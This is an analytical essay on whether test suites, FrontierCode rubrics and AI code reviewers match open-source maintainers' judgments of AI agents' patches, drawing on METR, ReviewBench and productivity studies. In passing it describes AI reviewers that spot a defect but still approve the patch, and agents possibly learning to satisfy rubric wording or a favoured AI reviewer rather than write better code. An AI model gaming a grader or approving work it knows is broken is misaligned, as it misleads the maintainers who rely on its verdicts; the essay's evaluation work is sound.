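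Maintainers judge each patch as part of a larger queue. Carter reports that in the Linux Foundation survey, 64% of maintainers from large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles. For projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had replaced code quality as the main concern. Maintainers estimated that low-quality AI submissions made up 25% of incoming PRs across all projects and 31% in larger ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

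A maintainer with a long queue of patches may close a promising one unread or approve a bad one after a quick look. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for good reviews, so they had less reason to do either. They probably looked more carefully than a tired volunteer would, and the bonus may have encouraged them to find more faults. If that made them equally strict with golden patches, the golden-patch baseline partly corrects for it.

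A project's AI policy can decide the outcome of a PR before anyone assesses the code. Of the projects surveyed, 35% have a policy that permits AI-assisted contributions, 23% plan to introduce one, 32% have none and plan none, and 10% ban such contributions outright. About three-quarters of existing policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and the same share make contributors personally responsible for testing the code and reviewing every line. An agent working alone can't take on that responsibility, however good its patch is. A maintainer who follows a ban has to refuse every AI patch regardless of quality, so those refusals aren't evidence of how good the code is.

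## Whether rubrics or AI reviewers can replace the maintainer

Paying maintainers to review every patch, as METR did, is too slow for a benchmark that must score every new model or a project that receives dozens of PRs a day. One cheaper approach is for maintainers to write their standards in advance as a rubric, which a program then applies to any number of patches, as in Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode. Another is for a language model to review each patch without a task-specific rubric. Both approaches can catch faults that SWE-bench's tests miss, but their developers haven't reported testing them against maintainers who judged the same patches blind.

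### How a FrontierCode rubric works

To build FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 developers who together maintain 36 open-source repositories. The developers created 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. For each task, the agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style, and a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode's agents therefore receive more guidance on project style than METR's did, so missing instructions are less likely to explain a low score.

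The maintainer who creates a task also writes its criteria, gives each one a weight, and decides which are blockers. Blockers cover problems that would stop the maintainer from merging, such as a wrong result, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability and type safety. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

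Suppose a rubric gives 50 points for correct behaviour, 20 for leaving unrelated files alone, 20 for readable names and 10 for type annotations, and the first two are blockers. A patch that lacks only the annotations scores 90. A patch whose only fault is changing an unrelated file scores 0 instead of 80, because that criterion is a blocker.

Some of the checks are ordinary. The grader adds the maintainer's tests to the repository and runs them. It also runs commands such as the build and the linter, which must finish without an error.

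The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail. In the invented price function, a test that "1200" gives 1200 would pass on the old code, so it couldn't detect the bug. A test with "1,200" would fail there. This check takes little effort, rejects tests that check nothing relevant, and covers part of the work that METR's maintainers had to ignore. A test that always fails would also meet the criterion, so the grader needs to run the agent's tests on the patched code too.

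Scope checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check whether the changes stay within a particular function. These limits stop an agent from rewriting a neighbouring module, though a limit that is too tight would fail a sound fix that has to change more code.

Another check deals with tests that are too specific, like the pylint test that required a function called `get_annotation`. A tool named mutagent has a language model edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to match the names and wording in the agent's patch, and the grader then runs the adapted tests as usual. An agent no longer fails for choosing a different name, but the model has to tell harmless differences from real ones. If it changed the expected result instead of the function's name, a broken patch could pass.

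To assess readability and design, a language model scores the patch against a written instruction, and the score has to reach a threshold. Models can be unreliable at this. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested 26 models as judges of code in *CodeJudgeBench* and warn that flawed judgments can undermine a benchmark. Shen and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs of the same judge disagreed and small changes to the prompt altered its verdicts. Luu's regrading of Snorkel's patches, where 23% of the verdicts on taste changed, is consistent with these findings. FrontierCode's narrower criteria may help, since a model can probably answer "does every warning go through the new function?" more consistently than "is this patch tasteful?"

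Cognition also tries to break each rubric before using it. The task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and looks for a wrong solution that passes. The author then writes a valid solution unlike the official one to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it. The author also writes four others meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. Devin looks for further loopholes. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

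### One blocker in detail

In the C++ task described earlier, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints messages to standard error, prefixed with `warning:`, whether or not the user has asked for detailed output. The agent then has to use it for every warning in the program.

The maintainer wants a warning with several lines to go through a single call. In shortened form:

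`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n" << "Second line\n";`

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";`
`std::cerr << "Second line\n";`

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place. Injected tests that compare the output can't distinguish them, and neither can the compiler or a test the agent writes. The difference matters only if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a file, because the second line would still go to the screen. One of the rubric's blockers requires the single call, so the patch scores zero.

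The instructions don't state this explicitly, but an agent could infer it. They require the new function in every warning message, and the second line is part of the message. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for the second line wouldn't work either, because it would print the `warning:` prefix twice.

It is less clear that a patch with this fault deserves the same score as one that doesn't compile. On a real project, the maintainer could point out the problem in one comment and merge the corrected patch a few minutes later. METR's yes-or-no verdicts have the same weakness, though METR also asked its maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable. FrontierCode's weights could convey similar information, but the blocker rule discards it for every patch that fails.

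### The scores and the change of version

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition calls these sets Extended, Main and Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Each score is the average of five runs at the model's best reasoning setting.

The sets overlap, so the low Diamond score is a poor guide to performance on the typical task. If Opus 4.8 used the same setting throughout, its three scores imply averages of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Diamond has only 50 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could give the 13.4% score a standard error of up to about five percentage points.

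Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, gives scores for newer models on the new version and on the previous one, 1.1:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
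| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Scores fell between the two columns because Cognition changed both the tasks and the standard, not because the models got worse. Compared with version 1.1, version 2.0 draws on 55% more repositories and adds security fixes and performance work. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blockers.

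Adding blockers would by itself lower the scores. Suppose a model's patches meet each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 70% of the patches would pass with seven blockers, and about 60% with ten, which is 43% more blockers. For a weaker model that meets each blocker 90% of the time, the pass rate would fall from about 48% to 35%. Comparing a score on version 2.0 with an older model's score on 1.1 would therefore understate progress, and the drop from 54.6% to 45.5% doesn't measure how much harder real work is than the old tasks.

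The June figures aren't directly comparable with those from version 1.1 either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version scores a run as zero if the agent consulted online sources containing the solution. Lu and colleagues describe no such rule for the June version.

A FrontierCode score also differs from the share of patches that would pass. If the patches that cleared every blocker earned 90% of the available weight on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 51% of patches had passed. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, which is the right figure to compare with METR's merge scores.

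### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Cognition's main evidence that the rubrics work is a comparison with SWE-bench Pro, which Lu and colleagues report in two ways. In one place, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors, which include false negatives, than "other leading benchmarks". These are different comparisons, so it would be a coincidence if both came to 81%, unless one of them is loosely worded.

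They base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts and chart both error rates, but don't say how many attempts they analysed or who decided that a verdict was wrong. The second omission matters because finding a rubric's mistakes requires a more reliable judgment of the patch than the rubric gives. If the people who wrote and approved the rubrics also supplied that judgment, the comparison would favour FrontierCode.

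The way of counting could also produce much of the difference. Suppose two graders are each wrong about one in five of the patches they pass. The first passes 80 of every 100 attempts, producing 16 false positives. The second has harder tasks and passes 15, producing 3. The second grader has 81% fewer false positives per attempt, but its passes are no more trustworthy. These numbers are invented, and the explanation is weaker if the reported 81% includes false negatives, because a grader that fails more patches has more chances to fail good ones. A fair comparison would report, for each benchmark, how often a passing patch is wrong and how often a failing patch is right.

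SWE-bench Pro is also an easy benchmark to improve on. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a pipeline that extracts changes from a project's history, has people write the requirements and check the tests, and then grades patches by tests alone. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. Another benchmark could have far fewer errors than that and still have many.

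Moreover, Lu and colleagues define errors by whether a solution is correct, so passing a working patch that no maintainer would want doesn't clearly count as an error. Even if the 81% figure is accurate, it mainly supports FrontierCode's tests of behaviour, not its distinctive claim about whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private, with the good reason that models could otherwise learn the answers in training. But researchers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by reading tasks that anyone could download. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition's leaderboard, and labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

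Cognition's own model, SWE-2, ranked third among the eight models on version 1.1 of the benchmark and sixth on version 2.0, so there is no sign in the scores that the company's commercial interest tilted the benchmark towards its own models. That interest could still affect which errors the company looks for and how it describes them.

Lu and colleagues say that a PR meeting a rubric's standards "would actually be approved", but they describe no quality-control step in which maintainers review the graded patches without knowing the grade. This is the most important gap, and the rubric author's trial solutions can't fill it, because they cover the mistakes that the author thought of and agents make others. A second maintainer of the same project might also have chosen different blockers. The maintainers whom Cognition quotes praise the care that went into the criteria, and 40 hours per task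 makes that credible, but careful criteria could still be stricter or more lenient than those maintainers' decisions on ordinary PRs.

There is some reason to expect them to be stricter. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the PR the project merged, up from 60% in June. Cognition says its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, including one security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. Version 2.0 also emphasises what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent has to fix both.

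These are sensible things to want from an agent, but they mean that some PRs the project itself merged might fail the rubric. Cognition could check by grading the original PRs where they address the same task. The result would give FrontierCode a golden baseline, like the 68% that METR measured for its maintainers. If only half of the merged PRs passed, a model's pass rate of 45% would be close to that of the work these projects accept from people.

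### AI reviewers without a rubric

FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours to prepare, at 40 hours each. That effort can be worthwhile when many models attempt the same tasks, but not for a patch that arrives once. An AI reviewer needs only general instructions, and teams already require its approval before merging a patch.

Shen and colleagues tested how well such a gate stops broken patches. They used the 90 Django patches described earlier, which had all passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 correct, according to the SWE-ABS tests and the team's later corrections. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, Opus (the strongest) and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, each reviewed every patch once at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

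The reviewer received the issue and a copy of the repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run the program and write its own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests behind the labels. Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses for Opus before the main run. They chose the statistical tests for Sonnet and Haiku after seeing the data, so those results are exploratory.

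| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
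| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had caught at low effort. Nearly all of this improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus passed 18 patches without any step-by-step thinking before answering, and 6 of them were wrong. Opus at low effort may therefore agree with the labels on correct patches partly because it passes patches by default.

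A reviewer like this only modestly raises the share of accepted patches that are correct. The stronger tests reject about 17% of passing Django patches, so of every 100 such patches, 83 would be correct and 17 wrong. Opus at high effort would accept about 78 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, raising the correct share from 83% to about 91%.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, an agent tool that puts every change through an AI review of this kind, and Zhang belongs to the same project. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate goes against their interest in the tool. Their correction of the labels after the reviews needs more scrutiny, because it lowered the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted at high effort from 55% to 45%. They rechecked all 90 labels by written rules, not just the ones where Opus had disagreed, and some changes went against the reviewers. The conclusions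 about effort and cost were the same with the original labels, but no independent person checked the corrections.

### Whether the accepted patches were really wrong

For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may require more than the issue does, according to a language model that compared them. It judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches and was unclear for 14. The remaining three did not fail any test, but the researchers had found an input that each patch handled incorrectly.

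Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 doubtful patches, 7 of the 14 unclear ones and only 1 of the 6 clear violations. Without the 32 doubtful patches, it accepted 8 of 23 (35%), while Sonnet accepted 9 of the 23 and Haiku 11. These are still high error rates for a gate, but with so few patches, the data are no longer convincing evidence that more effort helps.

Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the patches and was also one of the reviewers, and no person validated its work. If Opus wrongly treats a behaviour as optional, it will accept the patch as a reviewer and then classify that acceptance as justified when it sorts the issue. The pattern could partly reflect this shared mistake. The pattern could also be accurate, since SWE-ABS's tests do sometimes check for details that nobody asked for.

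A Django maintainer could resolve many of these cases. People who know a project treat some unstated expectations as part of the task, such as SymPy's ban on imaginary coordinates. A model reading only the issue might treat them as extras, and so might a model asked to decide what the issue requires.

Memorization may also have affected the reviews. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully memorized, compared with 31% for those it had partly memorized. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may compare the patch with the memorized fix and accept it if the two are closely similar, without checking the details. The memorized issues could also be harder to review, so the experiment doesn't show how the same models would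 do on new, private code.

### Finding a defect and refusing the patch

Across all settings, the AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they had identified the defect that made the patch wrong. Opus at high effort identified the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%) but still accepted 14 of those 36. Language models also judged whether the feedback identified the defect, again without human checks.

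GitHub's ReviewBench measures whether AI reviewers find problems, using representative pull requests and a reference list of known issues (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026, *ReviewBench*). It has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages (Help Net Security, *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*). To build the reference list, GitHub collected possible issues from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models, then merged duplicates and assessed each issue by a common rubric.

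The main measure for comparing reviewers is recall, the share of known issues that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match known issues. Since a reviewer may also find real issues that aren't already known, an AI judge assesses the extra findings to produce a second set of scores.

GitHub also tested whether several reviewers work better than one. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of ReviewBench's critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review. The best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The two models together still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

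The gain is small probably because the models tend to miss the same bugs. Shen and colleagues' data also suggest this. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their mistakes were unrelated, rejecting a patch whenever either model did would stop about 42 of the 55. It would actually stop 34, because both models rejected 22 of the same patches. It would also block every correct patch that either model wrongly rejected.

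GitHub sells AI review as part of Copilot. The recall figures may overstate how well AI reviewers perform, because AI models helped compile the list of known issues, and bugs that models find easily are more likely to be on it. In GitHub's tests with real users, the most expensive arrangement, which used eight reviewers, caught an estimated 67% of issues at a typical cost of $7.90 per review, while the cheapest caught 57% for $0.19. GitHub uses tests with users, rather than ReviewBench, as the final measure of whether a change to its reviewer helps.

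Neither experiment tested a model's verdict on whether to merge. ReviewBench scores only the findings, and whoever reads them decides whether to merge. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to refuse a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to mention style, security and performance only as feedback. So a patch that duplicates a library function should pass such a review.

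That limits how much these reviewers could narrow METR's gap. Going by the estimates from stronger tests, perhaps 11 to 25 of every 60 passing patches that METR's maintainers refused were broken. A reviewer that stops 55% of broken patches, like Opus at high effort, would have stopped roughly 6 to 14 of the 60. Most of the others need a judgment about quality, which these experiments didn't measure.

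### What a comparison with maintainers would need

The most direct test would have maintainers review patches that a rubric or AI reviewer has already judged. Researchers would pick some that passed and some that failed, remove the verdicts, and mix in human PRs that the project had merged. Two maintainers would review each patch separately, without knowing who wrote it. For FrontierCode, neither maintainer should have written the rubric. When testing an AI reviewer, researchers should give it the project's guidelines and ask whether to merge the patch.

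The target for a substitute is the rate at which two maintainers agree with each other, because a substitute is unlikely to agree with a maintainer more often than a colleague does. The agreement rate alone can mislead, though. METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of passing AI patches, so a program that refused everything would agree with them about 60% of the time. Two maintainers who each accepted 40% at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. The study would therefore have to report wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately. If the true agreement rate is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 patches.

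A cheap first step would be to have Opus 5.5 review the 265 passing AI patches and 47 golden patches for which METR already has maintainers' verdicts. At Shen and colleagues' price of 12 cents a review, the 265 AI patches would cost about $32. METR has only one verdict per patch, so this wouldn't show how the model compares with a second maintainer. It could show whether the model accepts far more patches than maintainers do, and whether it rejects golden patches at a similar rate.

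Researchers who only want to estimate the share of sound patches in a batch could use an imperfect reviewer if they knew its error rates. If the reviewer accepts sound patches at rate r and bad ones at rate f, and accepts a share m of the batch, the earlier formula q = (m − f) / (r − f) gives the share that is sound. For Opus at high effort, r is 94% and f is 45%, so if it accepted 70% of a batch, about half of the batch would be sound. Excluding the 32 doubtful patches lowers f to 35%, which would raise the estimate to 59%. The correction works only if the error rates measured on one set of patches also hold for the next.

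A rubric or AI reviewer that matches maintainers' decisions now may not do so for long if developers start to train agents against it. An agent could learn to satisfy the rubric's wording or to write code that a particular AI reviewer tends to approve, and the verdicts would then improve faster than the patches. To detect this, maintainers would have to review a fresh sample from each new generation of agents, though the sample could be far smaller than the full set of patches.

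## What test scores say about agents' ability and output

People take rising test scores as evidence that agents can handle longer tasks and are improving fast, and that developers who use them will produce more software. METR's review suggests that the tasks agents can finish alone are much shorter than the scores indicate, but it covers too few models to show whether the gap is growing. Studies find that developers who use AI produce more, though finished software increases far less than code does.

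### From 50 minutes to 8

For each model in its 2026 review, METR calculated two versions of the time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. In the first version, a patch counts as a success if it passes the tests, and in the second, a maintainer must also accept it.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
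|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR says that the tests overstate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon roughly sevenfold. For GPT-5 the factor is about 20, calculated from rounded figures, and the model drops from second place to joint last. One of METR's charts gives the average difference between the two versions of the horizon as 27.5 hours, but the unit must be minutes, given the figures above.

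Each SWE-bench task comes with an estimate of how long a person would need, given as a range such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR replaces each range with its geometric mean, in this case √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes. It then fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success p falls as the task length t grows. The curve can be written as:

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^b

The left side is the odds of success, H is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the odds fall. At t = H the odds are 1, so p is 50%. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

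The horizon H depends heavily on b. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of 30-minute tasks, and maintainers accept its work on 30% of them. The odds are 1.5 and 0.43. If b is 1, the two horizons are 45 and 13 minutes. If b is 0.5, they are 68 and 5.5 minutes. The same fall in the success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of 3.5 when b is 1 and by a factor of 12 when b is 0.5.

Estimating b well requires tasks of very different lengths. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrower range than METR's usual tasks, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data to find where some curves cross 50%. METR considers the large overstatement its most robust finding about horizons, but the exact factor for any one model is uncertain.

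The maintainers' version may also set a higher bar than the tests' version, because METR mentions no adjustment for the golden baseline in these fits. If it used the raw decisions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 8 minutes is the task length at which maintainers accept 50% of its patches, although they accepted only 68% of the golden patches. Half the golden rate is 34%, which the model would reach at about 16 minutes if b is 1, or 30 minutes if b is 0.5. Both are well short of the 50 minutes in the tests' version.

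### Why the factor doesn't carry over to METR's main series

Dividing the horizons in METR's main series by seven would be a mistake, because that series uses different tasks. Becker groups them into three families. One has tasks that take moments, such as picking out which of four files contains passwords. Another, HCAST, has longer software tasks that require the agent to use tools, and the third, RE-Bench, has open-ended research problems in machine learning. METR also timed people on these tasks, whereas SWE-bench has only rough estimates of how long its tasks take.

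The answer to the password question doesn't have to be merged or documented, so a maintainer's standards would change the score on tasks like it little or not at all. On a task that adds a feature to a large library, those standards could matter as much as they did in METR's review. The right correction would therefore differ from task to task, and nobody has measured it for the main series.

In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 38% pass rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours, which is roughly in line with its one-hour horizon in the main series. METR considers this substantial evidence that the core logic of the real issues was no harder than that of hour-long HCAST tasks. Yet none of the reviewed patches was mergeable. So a one-hour horizon can be accurate for self-contained tasks even though the model rarely finishes an hour-long issue to a project's standard.

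The human times in the main series come from skilled people who were new to the task, whom Becker compares to engineers in their first days or weeks in a job. A maintainer who knows the code may finish much faster, so an agent with a one-hour horizon could save that maintainer far less than an hour even if its work were always acceptable.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR estimated the trend by fitting straight lines to the five models' scores against their release dates. By this estimate, the adjusted merge score rises 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 20. Without the adjustment for the golden baseline, the difference is 15.5 points a year, with a standard error of 4.6.

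The algebra used to recover the average scores also gives the yearly gains. The two differences imply that test scores rose about 28 points a year and merge scores about 12.5, or 18 after the adjustment.

Even if passing patches stayed equally good, the merge score would rise by fewer points than the test score. On average, maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed. If that share had never changed, a 28-point rise in the test score would have raised the merge score by 11 points, or 16 after the adjustment. The adjusted rise would have been 12 points smaller than the test score's, and the observed difference was slightly less, at 9.6 points. METR's trend is therefore not evidence that passing the tests had become a worse sign of an acceptable patch.

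The estimate is also uncertain. Among the models that led the field at release, a group that excludes GPT-5, the lag is only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. That is consistent with anything from the merge score gaining 20 points a year on the test score to falling behind by 28. The lag also varied by project, with merge scores rising 21.4 points a year more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and 23.7 for pytest, but 12.1 points a year faster for scikit-learn.

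The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from the same data that merge rates haven't risen since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of METR's merge rates: a steady rise, a step up in late 2024 with no change afterward, and a flat line throughout. It leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the rest, and checks how well the fit predicts the missing model's rate. The flat line predicts best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise. The post concludes that language models have not become better at programming for over a year.

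That conclusion is too strong. The errors correspond to typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the three descriptions predict almost equally badly. The flat line predicts better than the step, although METR saw a large rise in acceptance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test that misses a rise of that size can't rule out a smaller one later. The four later models also all came out within less than a year, between early 2025 and September 2025.

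Readers in the forum thread *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected to METR's choice of models. The sample mixes top models with cheaper ones, which can hide progress at the top, and it ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which several developers regarded as a clear improvement. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges the reports of a recent jump but points out that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude 4.5 Sonnet. No published study yet appears to have had maintainers blindly review patches by models released in 2026. FrontierCode covers such models but uses an automatic grader.

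### What happens when developers use the tools

If an agent's patch needs more work, the developer can revise it or tell the agent what to change. The patch may then be merged, so the shortfall takes up the developer's time but doesn't lower the merge rate. METR's 2025 randomised trial measured that time.

Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real issues in large open-source projects that they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each issue, and when they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Becker, the developers expected AI to make them about 24% faster and afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. Issues took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

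At the time, leading models solved 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR says that the gap between tests and maintainers makes the slowdown in its developer trial slightly less surprising. Some of the time may go into fixing the agent's patches. In its 2025 study, METR roughly estimated that a patch needed 42 more minutes of work on average, while the whole issue had taken the original developer 78 minutes. A developer who started from the agent's patch would save time only if explaining the task, waiting and reading the result took less than 36 minutes. METR's reviewers could compare each patch with the finished human version, which a developer at work doesn't have. The comparison between the study and the trial is loose, because developers in the trial could use AI for any part of an issue and didn't have to hand over all of it.

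Screen recordings from the trial suggested other causes of the slowdown. Becker mentions developers who kept using AI where it didn't help, and issues that an expert could solve faster than explain. The recordings couldn't show how much each cause contributed, so the share of the slowdown due to poor code quality is unknown.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR doesn't trust either figure, because 30 to 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some developers declined to take part for the same reason. METR thinks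 the true speedup is larger, because the trial probably missed the cases where AI helps most.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, but the data can't be used to measure the speedup on tasks that developers never submitted.

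### More pull requests, less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged PRs within a year. The average number of PRs per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

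Part of that increase may have had other causes. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. They consider this an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, which are more like the projects in METR's trial, it raised output by only 12%, too little to distinguish from chance.

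The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, even though the company labelled about 90% of PRs as AI-written by the end. The share of PRs that undid earlier ones stayed flat. The high merge rate doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding that maintainers refused most passing patches, because developers at the company, like those using agents on GitHub, could fix or discard a patch before anyone else saw it. Review also became lighter, with the share of PRs that any human reviewed falling from 89% to 68% and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues therefore say that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality. They take the flat rate of reversals as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that rate would not reflect code that is merely hard to maintain.

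Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 merged PRs per quarter, found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for both AI-written and other PRs. Maintainers may be saving their attention for riskier changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in projects that merge some PRs unreviewed, 69% of agents' test PRs went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

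Adopting AI has not always increased the number of PRs a project merges. In the open-source repositories studied in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the average number of PRs opened rose from 5.1 to 6.3 after developers adopted AI, while the average number merged fell from 4.1 to 3.9. The typical repository had no PRs, so a minority of busy projects produced these averages.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested whether a higher benchmark score leads to more merged work. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. The share of users' PRs merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (interval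 −1.4 to 4.3). Developers who switched to newer models during 2026 merged 2.4% more PRs a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to 10.2%).

The merge rate had little room to improve, however, because developers who later switched were already getting 94.5% of their PRs merged within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 PRs from the Fable 5 comparison, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The number of merged PRs could rise more, but Hua compared only the weeks just before and after each upgrade, and the interval still allows a gain of 10%. The study is good evidence against a large, immediate jump in merged work, but weak evidence about whether the better model wrote better code.

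### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at what happened after code was merged. They matched each of more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects per developer by 50%, and software releases by 30%. Four app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown.

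Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks such as reviewing PRs and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong that limit is. If the two count equally at one stage of the work, and human effort stays at 1 while AI's output grows to A, the stage produces:

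Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

With A at 2.8, the measured increase in commits, Y is 1.24, and it can't exceed 1.26 even with unlimited AI output. If people have to repair or reject many patches, that would be one reason human effort is so hard to replace. The study can't isolate this effect, because it measures software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

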